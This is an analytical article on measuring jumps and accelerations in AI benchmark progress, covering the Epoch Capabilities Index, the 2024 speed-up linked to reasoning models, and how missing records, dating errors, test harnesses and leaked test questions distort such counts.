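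Forecasters have since turned to methods that use the date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicts a model's general ability from its release date, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert that ability into a benchmark score. The paper tests several versions of this method on 38 language models and six benchmarks. For frontier models, the best version had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from dates. This method is more useful than record numbers for predicting next year's scores. However, an average error doesn't show how often a new model scores far above its forecast, so the result can't replace the one-in-fifty estimate.

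Record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index allow a rough comparison with today's general models. The index has no ceiling, so gains are easier to compare in size than on an ordinary benchmark. Epoch AI's data include 17 increases in the best score between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The median gain was 2.0 points. The largest, 6.6 points, came with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and was 3.4 times the median. The logarithms of the 17 gains have a standard deviation of 0.9, close to the value of about 1 that Erdil and Sevilla found for individual benchmarks.

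None of the 17 gains was ten times the median, but the model predicts only 0.2 or 0.3 such gains among so few records, so the data are consistent with the estimate but don't test it much. The small gains are also unreliable, because the 90% confidence interval for an AI model's score is often 3 to 6 points wide. Comparing a gain with the previous one can produce a large ratio when the previous gain was small. Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the record by 2.8 points, and this gain was 9.6 times the previous one, mainly because GPT-5 Pro had raised the record by only 0.3. More recently, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Its lead of 2 points over the next-best model, Claude Fable 5.1, was about the size of the median gain.

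Records on the index have also become more frequent. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led for about a year, while no later model had led for much more than three months. After o1-mini, the record rose 12 times in 21 months, or about seven times a year. For any given chance that a single record is unusually large, the chance of seeing one within a year is therefore much higher now than it was in 2023.

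Erdil and Sevilla's statistical model does not allow for breaks in trend, a limitation that became clear when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI found that, on three of the four capability measures it studied, reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. The statistical model could fit the jump as unusually large noise, but it would still predict that later gains would keep shrinking as before.

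### Whether benchmarks were far from saturation

Erdil and Sevilla also concluded from the slope that AI benchmarks were far from saturation. If the slope is below −1, gains shrink so fast that their sum approaches a limit. For example, gains of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a slope of −2, never add up to more than about 1.64. With a slope of −1 or above, the sum grows without limit, and the error rate approaches zero. The slope for speedrunning was −0.93, too close to −1 to show whether record times were approaching a floor. The slope for benchmarks was −0.57, which gave no sign of a floor.

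Erdil and Sevilla expected most benchmarks to have a minimum possible error above zero, and progress to slow as systems approached it. They concluded that this slowdown had not yet begun.

The evidence for this was weak even in 2023. A trajectory with four or five gains is little evidence of what would happen after fifty. The conclusion also assumes a power law. If gains instead shrink exponentially, which fits the data almost as well, their sum always has a limit. A benchmark on which progress has stopped also adds no new gains, so the data contain little of the stagnation that the model would need to detect. Ott and colleagues, who also used Papers with Code, classified 35% of their trajectories as saturating early or stagnating. Part of the difference comes from their use of raw scores, on which steady progress in log-odds looks like a slowdown near the ceiling.

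*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* has since found that nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks it examined are saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Most of these benchmarks were not in the 2021 data, so the scores don't directly refute Erdil and Sevilla. Rapid saturation is also compatible with their finding that gains were shrinking slowly, because a benchmark reaches its ceiling sooner if progress doesn't slow down. But anyone who took "far from saturation" to mean that benchmarks would keep separating the best systems for many years was wrong.

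This also limits any attempt to repeat the study on newer data. A benchmark that goes from very hard to solved within a few AI model releases has only a few records. If the last one is a perfect score, the statistical model cannot measure that gain without an adjustment. Large gains in ability could also go uncounted because the benchmark had no room left to show them.

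## Finding jumps and changes of pace in a combined index

A benchmark shows little progress between models once it is saturated, or when it is so hard that they all score near zero. For example, GPT-2, from 2019, and the GPT model before it would both score 0% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and some last only months. A change of pace can therefore go unmeasured if it happens when an older benchmark is already saturated and scores on the newer one are still near zero.

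*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a way to join many benchmarks into one long scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the version that Epoch AI keeps up to date.

### How the scale works

The method gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. It then assumes that

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

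where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small improvement then brings most of them within reach at once.

The equation also means that the log-odds of a score equal slope × (capability − difficulty). On a single benchmark, the index therefore works just like the log-odds scale used earlier to measure jumps. Unlike that scale, the index can continue after a benchmark is full, as long as some models have scores on both the old benchmark and a newer one.

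Suppose four models have taken an easy benchmark, a hard one or both:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | – | −1 |
| A | 73% | 5% | 1 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | – | 88% | 3.5 |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can give the easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The capabilities of Old, A and B are then the log-odds of their scores on it. Between A and B, capability rises by 1 while the log-odds on the hard benchmark rise by 2, from −3 to −1, so the hard benchmark has a slope of 2. B has a capability of 2, and its log-odds of −1 put it half a unit below the hard benchmark's difficulty, which must therefore be 2.5. New has log-odds of 2 on the hard benchmark, so its capability is one unit above that difficulty, at 3.5. Old's capability is −1, so New is 4.5 units more capable, although the two were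 never tested on the same benchmark.

If A, B and New came out a year apart, the record on the hard benchmark rose by 22 points and then by 61. In percentage points, New came 1.8 years early. On the combined scale the steps are 1 and 1.5, so New came only half a year early. But this result depends heavily on the two models that link the benchmarks. If B had scored 22% on the hard benchmark instead of 27%, New's capability would be 3.9 and New would have come 0.9 years early.

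A program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark combinations. Its anchor was WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The fit uses no release dates or figures for computing power, so it does not assume that capability grows steadily over time.

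Epoch AI later rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit in the original paper equals about 24 points on the index.

A single number for each model is a simplification, but it predicts most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. The errors followed a pattern, with several Claude models scoring higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench.

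### A simulated acceleration

The paper also tested how soon the method would detect a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress. In a typical simulation, 600 imaginary models and 30 benchmarks appeared between 2020 and 2030. Capabilities grew steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while benchmark difficulties kept rising at the old rate. Each model was scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation discarded scores very close to 0% or 100%.

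The researchers then estimated capabilities from the scores alone. They fitted two connected straight lines to the leading models' estimated capabilities, using the program to find where the lines should meet. If the second line was sufficiently steeper than the first, they counted it as a detected acceleration.

The method detected the doubling within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

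Epoch AI describes this as a possible early warning of AI systems speeding up AI research. However, the method also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method detected every one, only about 23% of its alarms would be genuine. The paper therefore recommends using an alarm as a reason to investigate, together with other evidence.

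### The acceleration of 2024

Applied to real scores, the same procedure placed a break in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.35 units a year before the break and by 0.69 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast and just below the paper's threshold of 2. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 gave a smaller acceleration, of about 1.7 times, in mid-2024.

In December 2025 Epoch AI repeated the analysis on the index. It kept only the 17 models that set a record, out of 149 released over four years. Two connected lines again fitted best, with a break in April 2024.

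| | Best estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

To check that the break did not depend on a few models, Epoch AI drew 2,000 random resamples of the record scores. The two-line model beat a single line in 80% to 90% of them, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity. This is fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but not that it did so abruptly, because the two-line model was compared only with a single straight line, and a smoothly accelerating curve might have done as well.

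In April 2026, Epoch AI compared how well eight curves predicted later results. One was a straight line, another allowed a single bend, and a third consisted of two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The other five accelerated smoothly at different rates, the fastest being a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. The study fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the next six months, then added another result and repeated this. This test is harder than fitting past scores, because a flexible curve can follow them closely and still forecast badly.

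The analysis covered four measures:

- **The ECI**, from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 onwards.
- **METR's time horizon**, at a success rate of 50%. Epoch AI used its logarithm, so that each doubling counts equally.
- **A mathematics index**, built from individual questions on several competition and research-level tests.
- **An index based on WeirdML V2**, in which models get five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems and cannot use outside tools.

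Progress accelerated on the first three of the four listed here. The two separate lines, with their one-off jump and steeper trend for reasoning models, gave the best forecasts for those three, while a single straight line did best on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not concentrated their recent training on such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

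The conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data. One of these connected successive records with sloping lines instead of steps, so that more frequent releases alone would not look like faster progress. Several smoothly accelerating curves also forecast well on individual measures, so the one-off jump is less certain than the acceleration. Epoch AI adds that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies can train models on the results. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

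### Separating the jump from the faster pace

The December analysis could not distinguish a jump from a change of pace because it required the two lines to meet. Under that constraint, a sudden rise in level has to show up as a steeper slope or an earlier break. That effect may explain why the break came five months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models in the data.

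Fitting separate lines to non-reasoning and reasoning models can show both a jump and a change of pace. In Epoch AI's December data, lines fitted to the record scores, starting with GPT-3.5, rise by 4.5 points a year for non-reasoning models and 13.5 for reasoning models. When o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was 6.8 points above the non-reasoning line, a jump equal to about a year and a half of progress at the earlier rate.

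The faster pace added 9 points a year to what the old trend would have produced, so after about nine months it had contributed as much as the jump, and after that it contributed more. A forecaster in September 2024 who allowed for the jump but not the faster pace would have made errors that grew over time.

The year and a half is a rough figure because the earlier line depends on only six models, four of which came out within three months of each other in 2024. Epoch AI estimated a rate of 8.3 points a year from a longer period, and at that rate the same 6.8 points would equal about ten months.

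The rise was also spread over more than one release. The next table shows the discontinuity in years for individual records, calculated using the average rate since the first record. The results depend on whether the trajectory starts with the earliest model in the data, from December 2021, or with GPT-4 in March 2023.

| Record | Gain in points | Early by, if the trend starts in 2021 | Early by, if it starts with GPT-4 |
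|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 4.0 | 0.4 years | 1.8 years |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 4.1 | 0.1 years | 0.5 years |
| o1, December 2024 | 5.9 | 0.2 years | 0.6 years |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 3.7 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |

No record in the longer trajectory came even half a year early. The 1.8 years for Gemini 1.5 Pro is larger because the record had risen by only 2.5 points in the 14 months before. That figure is also unreliable, since GPT-4's confidence interval of 115 to 133 includes Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 132. A count with a two-year threshold would find no jump in the index from either starting point, even though there was a change large enough to mislead forecasters.

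The time horizon results are similar. In Epoch AI's copy of METR's results, which begins with GPT-2 in 2019, the largest discontinuity is about 0.4 years. It came in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 raised the record from 162 minutes to 289. The same model scored 4 points below the record on the ECI. Neither series shows a single release far ahead of the long-run trend, but a different release stood out in each.

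The two measures also differ on when growth sped up and by how much. The December analysis found that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, while growth in the ECI sped up by about 90% in April 2024. METR itself had suggested that the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024, which would be a speed-up of 75%.

A large difference between two well-known models is not necessarily a jump either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that capability rose by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although its GPT-3 estimate is based on sparse data, and by about 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Many people nevertheless found the second improvement less impressive, which the paper suggests may be because many notable models were released between GPT-4 and GPT-5. When those models are included, the rise is a series of smaller steps that a comparison of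 GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone would show as one jump.

### The latest scores

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the index. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI reports that the new score is above the trend for reasoning models before Astra, but cautions that it is only one data point.

The gain of 5 points is two and a half times the median gain between 2023 and mid-2026, but it put Fable 5.2 only roughly four months ahead of the trend. At 15.5 points a year, a line from Gemini 3 Pro's 154 in November 2025 would have reached about 169 by the day Fable 5.2 came out. The record instead rose by 20 points in that time, which was slightly less than a year. This could be the beginning of another change of pace, but the last few data points are not enough to distinguish that from an unusually good release.

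Small gains on the index are hard to interpret because older scores also move. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points when Lee reported on it, 3 fewer than in November. Epoch AI refits all the scores together whenever it adds results, and has also changed its statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces a version that has better-justified uncertainty estimates and can give the probability that one model is more capable than another. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 changed by only about 1 point on average.

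Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. In a simple list of records, both comparisons appear settled. A more careful count of jumps could weight each record by the probability that it is a real improvement.

### An index of thousands of specialised benchmarks

Douglas and Verstyuk's index, the Aggregate State of the Art in ML, combines benchmark results downloaded from Papers with Code in November 2024. It tracks improvements in record scores, much as a stock market index tracks changes in share prices, and does not estimate any model's capability.

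For each day, Douglas and Verstyuk calculated the percentage improvement on each benchmark with a new record. They averaged these improvements, giving more weight to benchmarks with more results. They multiplied the average by the number of benchmarks with new records and divided by the number of benchmarks added during the past year. The index grew by the resulting percentage that day.

Suppose that on one day the record rises from 50% to 60% on a benchmark with 30 results, and from 80% to 84% on one with 10 results. The relative improvements are 20% and 5%, and their average, weighted by number of results, is 16.25%. If 1,000 benchmarks joined the data in the past year, the index rises by 2/1,000 of that average, or about 0.03%. Even a large improvement on a single benchmark hardly affects the index. Single benchmarks had more effect in the early years, when there were far fewer of them.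 Two of the increases that Douglas and Verstyuk highlight came from one benchmark each.

Douglas and Verstyuk found that the index grew exponentially at a roughly constant rate over long periods, doubling about every two and a half to three years. AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten years, over a much longer period. They also noticed somewhat faster growth recently, which they think may reflect a rising share of the world's computing power going to AI.

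This is consistent with the acceleration in the ECI, because the data end only two months after the first reasoning models appeared and mostly describe specialised systems. The two trends can also have different shapes without conflicting, because Douglas and Verstyuk found steady percentage growth, which can look like a straight line on a scale that is close to logarithmic, as the ECI's is.

The size of an improvement in their index also depends on how a benchmark reports its results. Going from 98% to 99% correct counts as a gain of about 1%, but if the benchmark reports errors instead, the same improvement is a fall from 2% to 1% and counts as a gain of 50%. The index is therefore better suited to describing the general pace of research over a decade than to measuring the size of individual jumps.

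### Jumps that an average hides

Averaging reduces noise, but it can also hide a real jump in one area. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model to which Anthropic had initially restricted access because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in discovering them was unclear.

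If an index gave equal weight to ten areas, a model that was seven months ahead in one and on trend in the other nine would be only three weeks ahead overall. At 15.5 points a year, that is less than 1 point on the ECI, too little to notice. The ECI does not weight areas equally, but it dilutes a lead in one area in a similar way. It also leaves out many of the cybersecurity benchmarks that Epoch AI collects, which count only towards a separate Cyber ECI.

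A narrow jump can matter a lot in practice. Epoch AI counted around 1,500 serious software flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Anthropic had given Mythos to partner organisations specifically to find and fix flaws, so the increase does not measure the model's lead over its predecessors. A concentrated effort with a slightly weaker model might also have produced a sharp rise.

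Separate scores for mathematics and software engineering show differences that a combined index hides. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, compared with a general score of 166. According to Epoch AI, a mathematics score of 170 means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as would be expected of a model with a general score of 170. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and general scores equals about three months of progress at recent rates. GPT-6 Astra had the highest general score, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher in software engineering, at 167. Anyone counting jumps should calculate them for these separate scores as well as for the general one.

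### Whether a point always means the same amount

Epoch AI says that the index is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that other quantities people care about need not be linear in ECI points. For example, when the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

The equal steps come from the equation, however, not from an independent measurement of ability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the S-shaped curve treats an improvement from 50% to 73% as about the same size as one from 88% to 95%. A straight line would make the first more than three times as large. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried a straight line with a floor at 0% and a ceiling at 100%, which predicted held-out scores about as well as the S-shaped curve. The scores therefore do not determine which steps are really equal,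 so the index still has the Y-axis problem.

The mix of benchmarks causes another difficulty. Many benchmarks released around 2024 test mathematics, programming and other multi-step problems, which suit reasoning models particularly well. Because the method gives each model only one number, this advantage can look like a gain in general capability. In the example with two benchmarks, suppose the hard one consists mainly of such problems and New would have scored 73% on a broader test of the same difficulty. Its capability would then be 3, exactly on trend, instead of 3.5.

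METR's time horizon could have a similar flaw. Its set of tasks combines very short software actions with much longer projects, and the method uses a single slope for all of them. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress will appear to speed up as models move from the short tasks to the long ones. The best time horizon rose from about 9 minutes at the start of 2024 to 39 minutes at the end, so the leading models may have been moving to the longer tasks at about the time of the apparent acceleration. METR's tasks are not among the 38 benchmarks in the original index, but if both series have this flaw, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

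This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the original paper's checks rule out some simpler ones:

- The researchers refitted the scale 100 times after randomly removing benchmarks. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55, with a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64.
- Using a different benchmark as the anchor made little difference to the estimated capabilities.
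- They compared benchmarks that leading companies had cited in their own publicity or papers with benchmarks that the companies had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.

These results make it unlikely that one odd benchmark or selective reporting by companies produced the overall trend. They are weaker evidence about the acceleration. When benchmarks are removed at random, most of the samples still shift towards reasoning problems in the same way, and the published result of that test concerns the average pace, not the acceleration. The comparison of the two groups used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so it cannot show whether newer benchmarks favour newer models more than the old ones did.

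A more direct test would be to refit the index using only benchmarks from before 2024 and look for the same break. But many of those benchmarks are now too close to saturation to separate the newest models, which was the reason for building a combined index. Another test would be to compare the index with a measure that does not depend on a choice of benchmarks, such as a model's error in predicting ordinary text.

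## How missing and strategically timed results change the count

Counting jumps means taking a collection's scores and dates as given. But a collection usually lacks some of the records on the benchmarks it covers, and researchers may have reasons to publish a large advance in small pieces. Wrong dates, changes in how people run a test, and models trained on the test questions can also create or hide jumps.

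### How many records Papers with Code missed

Ott and colleagues checked how complete Papers with Code was. They picked ten language datasets and ten vision datasets at random, then used Google Scholar to find the 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read a random sample of 365 citing papers and found new record results in 14, or 3.8%. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers would contain record results. Papers with Code had record results from 95 papers, about a third as many.

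The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only 14 papers. A 95% confidence interval for the 3.8% runs from about 2.3% to 6.3%, which puts coverage between 20% and 55%. The true range is probably wider, because there were only 20 datasets and coverage may differ a lot between them. It is also unclear what the 14 papers represent. Ott and colleagues describe looking for records that Papers with Code lacked, but their calculation treats the 14 as all the papers with records. If the 14 are only the missing ones, the total rises to 386 papers and coverage falls to about 25%.

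*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) had found better coverage using a different test. Of 46,774 papers published at ten leading conferences between 2015 and 2020, 58.9% were on Papers with Code. Those papers had received 89.3% of the citations, so most of the missing ones were rarely cited.

The two findings are compatible, because the site could list a paper without listing all its results. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover this. *Lessons from Deep Learning applied to Scholarly Information Extraction* (2022) describes a paper that used four datasets (COCO, ImageNet, Kinetics and Cityscapes) but that the site listed only under COCO. The estimate of one third is more relevant to counting jumps, because it concerns record results themselves.

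Koch and colleagues also found that coverage of papers rose from 38.9% for 2015 to 68.8% for 2020. If coverage of records rose similarly, older trajectories have more gaps, and steps could seem to shrink over time because coverage improved.

Missing results probably also help explain why only 51% of benchmarks in Ott and colleagues' data have results from three or more dates. If a collection includes each record with a probability of one third, a benchmark with six records has a 32% chance of having at least three included, and a benchmark with nine has a 62% chance. A count of jumps therefore leaves out many benchmarks that had a usable history.

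### What gaps do to the size of a step

Suppose that every true step on a benchmark is the same size and that a collection catches each record with a probability of one third, independently of the others. A recorded step then covers all the true steps since the last recorded result. The chance that it covers exactly k of them is

(1/3) × (2/3)^(k − 1)

The average is three, so the recorded steps are three times too large on average. The median is two. Sometimes a collection misses many records in a row, so the next recorded step looks large even though nothing unusual happened.

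| Size of recorded step | True steps covered | Share of recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 times the recorded median | 4 or more | 30% |
| At least 3 times | 6 or more | 13% |
| At least 5 times | 10 or more | 2.6% |
| At least 10 times | 20 or more | 0.05% |

At any coverage between 20% and 55%, missing records can easily produce a threefold step but almost never a tenfold one, with the share of tenfold steps never exceeding about 0.2%. Missing records are therefore unlikely to explain Erdil and Sevilla's estimate that up to one record in fifty is a tenfold gain.

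Missing results hide more tenfold jumps than they create. If one true step is ten times as large as the others, the recorded step that contains it also contains four ordinary steps on average. Its average size is therefore 14, only seven times the recorded median of two. About 8% of such jumps would still be recorded as tenfold.

However, a collection is probably not equally likely to include every record, because spectacular results attract more attention and volunteers are more likely to enter them. If Papers with Code had included every very large advance but only a third of the ordinary records, a true frequency of one very large advance in fifty records would appear as about one in seventeen. Missing results can also create false records. If the collection lacks a score of 70%, a later score of 65% may wrongly appear to set a record.

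### When gaps affect a measure in years

Discontinuity in years subtracts elapsed time, so it is less sensitive to gaps. A missing result can still inflate it when progress is uneven and the result falls just before the apparent jump. Suppose a benchmark's record was 40% in January 2018, 46% in January 2019, 55% in July 2019 and 64% in January 2020. Based on the average rate since the first record, the 55% came 1.0 years early and the 64% came 0.4 years early. If the collection lacks the 55%, the 64% appears two years early, because it is a gain of 18 points in one year against a trend of 6 points a year. If the collection lacks the 46% instead, the 55% is only the second record and has no earlier trend to compare with, so the largest remaining discontinuity is 0.4 years, for the 64%.

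AI Impacts considered it more important to find data from just before an apparent discontinuity than from between two records that differed little. The same check is practical for AI benchmarks. Nobody can read every paper that cites a thousand datasets, but a count with a high threshold might produce only a few dozen candidate jumps. For each one, a researcher can search the papers published between the previous recorded result and the jump.

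Searching for missing results can also make a jump larger. If the search found a score of 47% from December 2019 and nothing higher, the 64% score would be 4.6 years early, because earlier progress would have been slower than it had seemed.

### Researchers who stop at the record

Even a complete collection can make progress look smoother than the underlying advances. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that researchers often improve a system only until it beats the record. A new method that could have produced a large jump then produces a small one, and later papers report the rest of the gain.

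Greenblatt's example is batch normalization, a method that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. *Batch Normalization* (2015) reports that an ensemble of six networks using it cut the ImageNet record from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt considers this gain far too small for a method whose removal would greatly harm later models, even after retuning. Greenblatt thinks the researchers probably stopped once they had the record. Greenblatt considers residual networks an exception because they made it easy to beat the record by a wide margin.

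There is good evidence that batch normalization reduced error more than the record suggests. *ImageNet pre-trained models with batch normalization* (2016) reports results from adding it to two older designs, with a single network tested on one crop of each image. The error fell from 19.6% to 18.1% for AlexNet and from 9.9% to 8.8% for VGG19. Measured in log error, these gains are about three and five times the record step, respectively.

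This doesn't show why the record step was small. The previous record also dated from 2015, so it was only weeks old when the batch normalization paper appeared in February. It came from a different team with its own improvements, so the 0.12 points are the difference between two teams' best systems. At ImageNet's average pace from 2012 to 2017, such a gain would take around three weeks, so the result may have been roughly on trend without anyone holding back results.

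If researchers stop at the record, the effect on a count could still be large. Suppose an error rate has been falling by 10% a year and a new method can halve it. If one team achieves the whole gain three months after the last record, the result is 6.3 years ahead of the trend. If different teams achieve it in six equal steps on a log scale, three months apart, each step is less than a year ahead. The count would miss the jump, although the error rate would fall much faster than before for a year and a half. Researchers could check for this by measuring how far the record is ahead of the old trend after a fixed period, such as two years, or by testing the same system with and without the new method, as in the experiments on AlexNet and VGG19.

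Commenters on Greenblatt's post raised several other points:

- ImageNet scores were so close to the ceiling that small gains in percentage points meant little, especially since some of the labels were wrong. This explains only part of the example, because the batch normalization record was also small on log error, at 2.4% of the remaining error.
- Incentives may add points to the curve, but they do not prevent discontinuities. In particular, they may not make the last steps before AGI any smoother.
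- Early innovations in a technology tend to be more abrupt than later ones, as with aeroplanes. If AI is already maturing, many people will be working hard for tiny improvements just before AGI too, so the incentives may not be very different from those on benchmarks.

One reply to the last point was that simple discoveries with large effects might still come late, because researchers may not explore the possibilities efficiently. Greenblatt concludes only that smooth benchmarks are weaker evidence of smooth future progress if incentives change.

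Greenblatt considers other explanations in *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress*. One is that people improve chips, software and training settings at the same time, which is much like Google DeepMind's argument about independent contributions. Another is that progress consists of many small discoveries. One commenter found this second explanation the most convincing and added that researchers probably make the big discoveries first.

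If researchers stop improving a method once it beats the record, many new scores should be only just above the old ones, and tests of the new methods should regularly show much larger gains than the records do. If discoveries are mostly small, those tests should show small gains too. Nobody appears to have compared record gains with test gains across many papers, so batch normalization remains a suggestive example.

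Many small records may also be due to luck. *Position* (Oh, 2026) compared the top models on ten benchmarks that average scores over several tasks or datasets. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one of three tests: a meaningful lead, wins on more than 60% of the tasks, and a lead that survives the removal of a few tasks. The paper compared pairs of leading models, not successive records, so the share of lucky records could differ. Lucky records make jumps a smaller share of all records, but they also shrink the typical step, so an ordinary gain can look large by comparison.

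On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best, which can inflate the published score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimates by simulation that testing ten versions raises the highest score by about 100 points, equivalent to winning 64% of votes against an equally good model. Experiments on the real site confirmed that entering several versions helps even when they are identical. This creates false jumps when a company starts testing this way or tests more versions than before. Collecting new votes for only the published version would reveal the inflation.

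### Wrong dates

Dating a record too late makes it look less impressive, but usually makes the next record look more impressive. Suppose a benchmark's only records are 40% in January 2018, 46% in January 2019 and 64% in January 2020. The last one is two years early, but only 1.5 years early if someone dates it by its conference publication in July 2020 instead of its first appearance.

Errors in the previous result's date matter more because they also change the estimated rate of progress. The 64% appears four years early if the collection dates the 46% to July 2019, but exactly on trend if it dates the 46% to July 2018. Many older entries in the EFF's data could be wrong by this much. When AI Impacts knew only a range of years for a result, it used the latest, which is cautious for that result but can exaggerate the next jump.

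Epoch AI dates a score by the model's release, which can cause a different problem if the model changes afterward. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that scores from a live model may differ from those at launch. If a company has improved a model without renaming it, a new test assigns the improved score to the old date. The model then looks further ahead of its time than it was, and its successor looks less far ahead. Testing a fixed version of the model avoids this. For other dating errors, the simplest check is to repeat the calculation with the earliest and latest plausible dates and keep only the jumps that appear both times.

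### Different test setups

An AI agent's score depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and controls when it retries. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point range among the six leading models on the standard harness. On a benchmark where the record rises by 6 points a year, it would look like more than a year and a half of progress.

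Differences between sources can be just as large for simpler tests. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which compares published scores for many models, gives two results for GPT-OSS-120B on Multi-challenge. NVIDIA reported 58.29, while the benchmark owner's leaderboard listed 45.34. For two other benchmarks in the comparison, the sources used different versions.

Differences in test setup probably create more false jumps than they hide real ones, because developers have a reason to present a new model in the setup that suits it best, while the old record may come from a plainer one. They can also hide a real jump when a strong new model has only been tested in a basic setup.

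A researcher can check a jump by running the old and new models with the same harness, though that harness may suit some models better than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different harnesses agree on the ranking of models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, although the OnlineMind2Web estimate is very uncertain. The paper therefore recommends testing the same models with several harnesses.

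Repeating each test also matters because results can change even when the setup stays the same. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), rerunning a Claude Sonnet model with the same setup changed its success rate from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks out of 15. By comparison, changing the harness moved GPT-4o's success rate by 0.267, or four tasks.

### Leaked test questions

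If a benchmark's questions and answers enter a model's training data, the model can score highly by recalling them. The first model to benefit may show a false jump. Later models then have less room to improve, so a real jump may go unnoticed.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for leaked questions by letting a model continue writing after it had answered a question. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of this text was in their input. The study counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval.

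The study then recalculated four models' scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE originally had the highest average, 85.17, which was 5 points ahead of the next-best model. Its recalculated average was 68.55, the lowest of the four. This may understate ERNIE's ability, because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. However, the test can miss leaked questions that a model remembers but doesn't write out.

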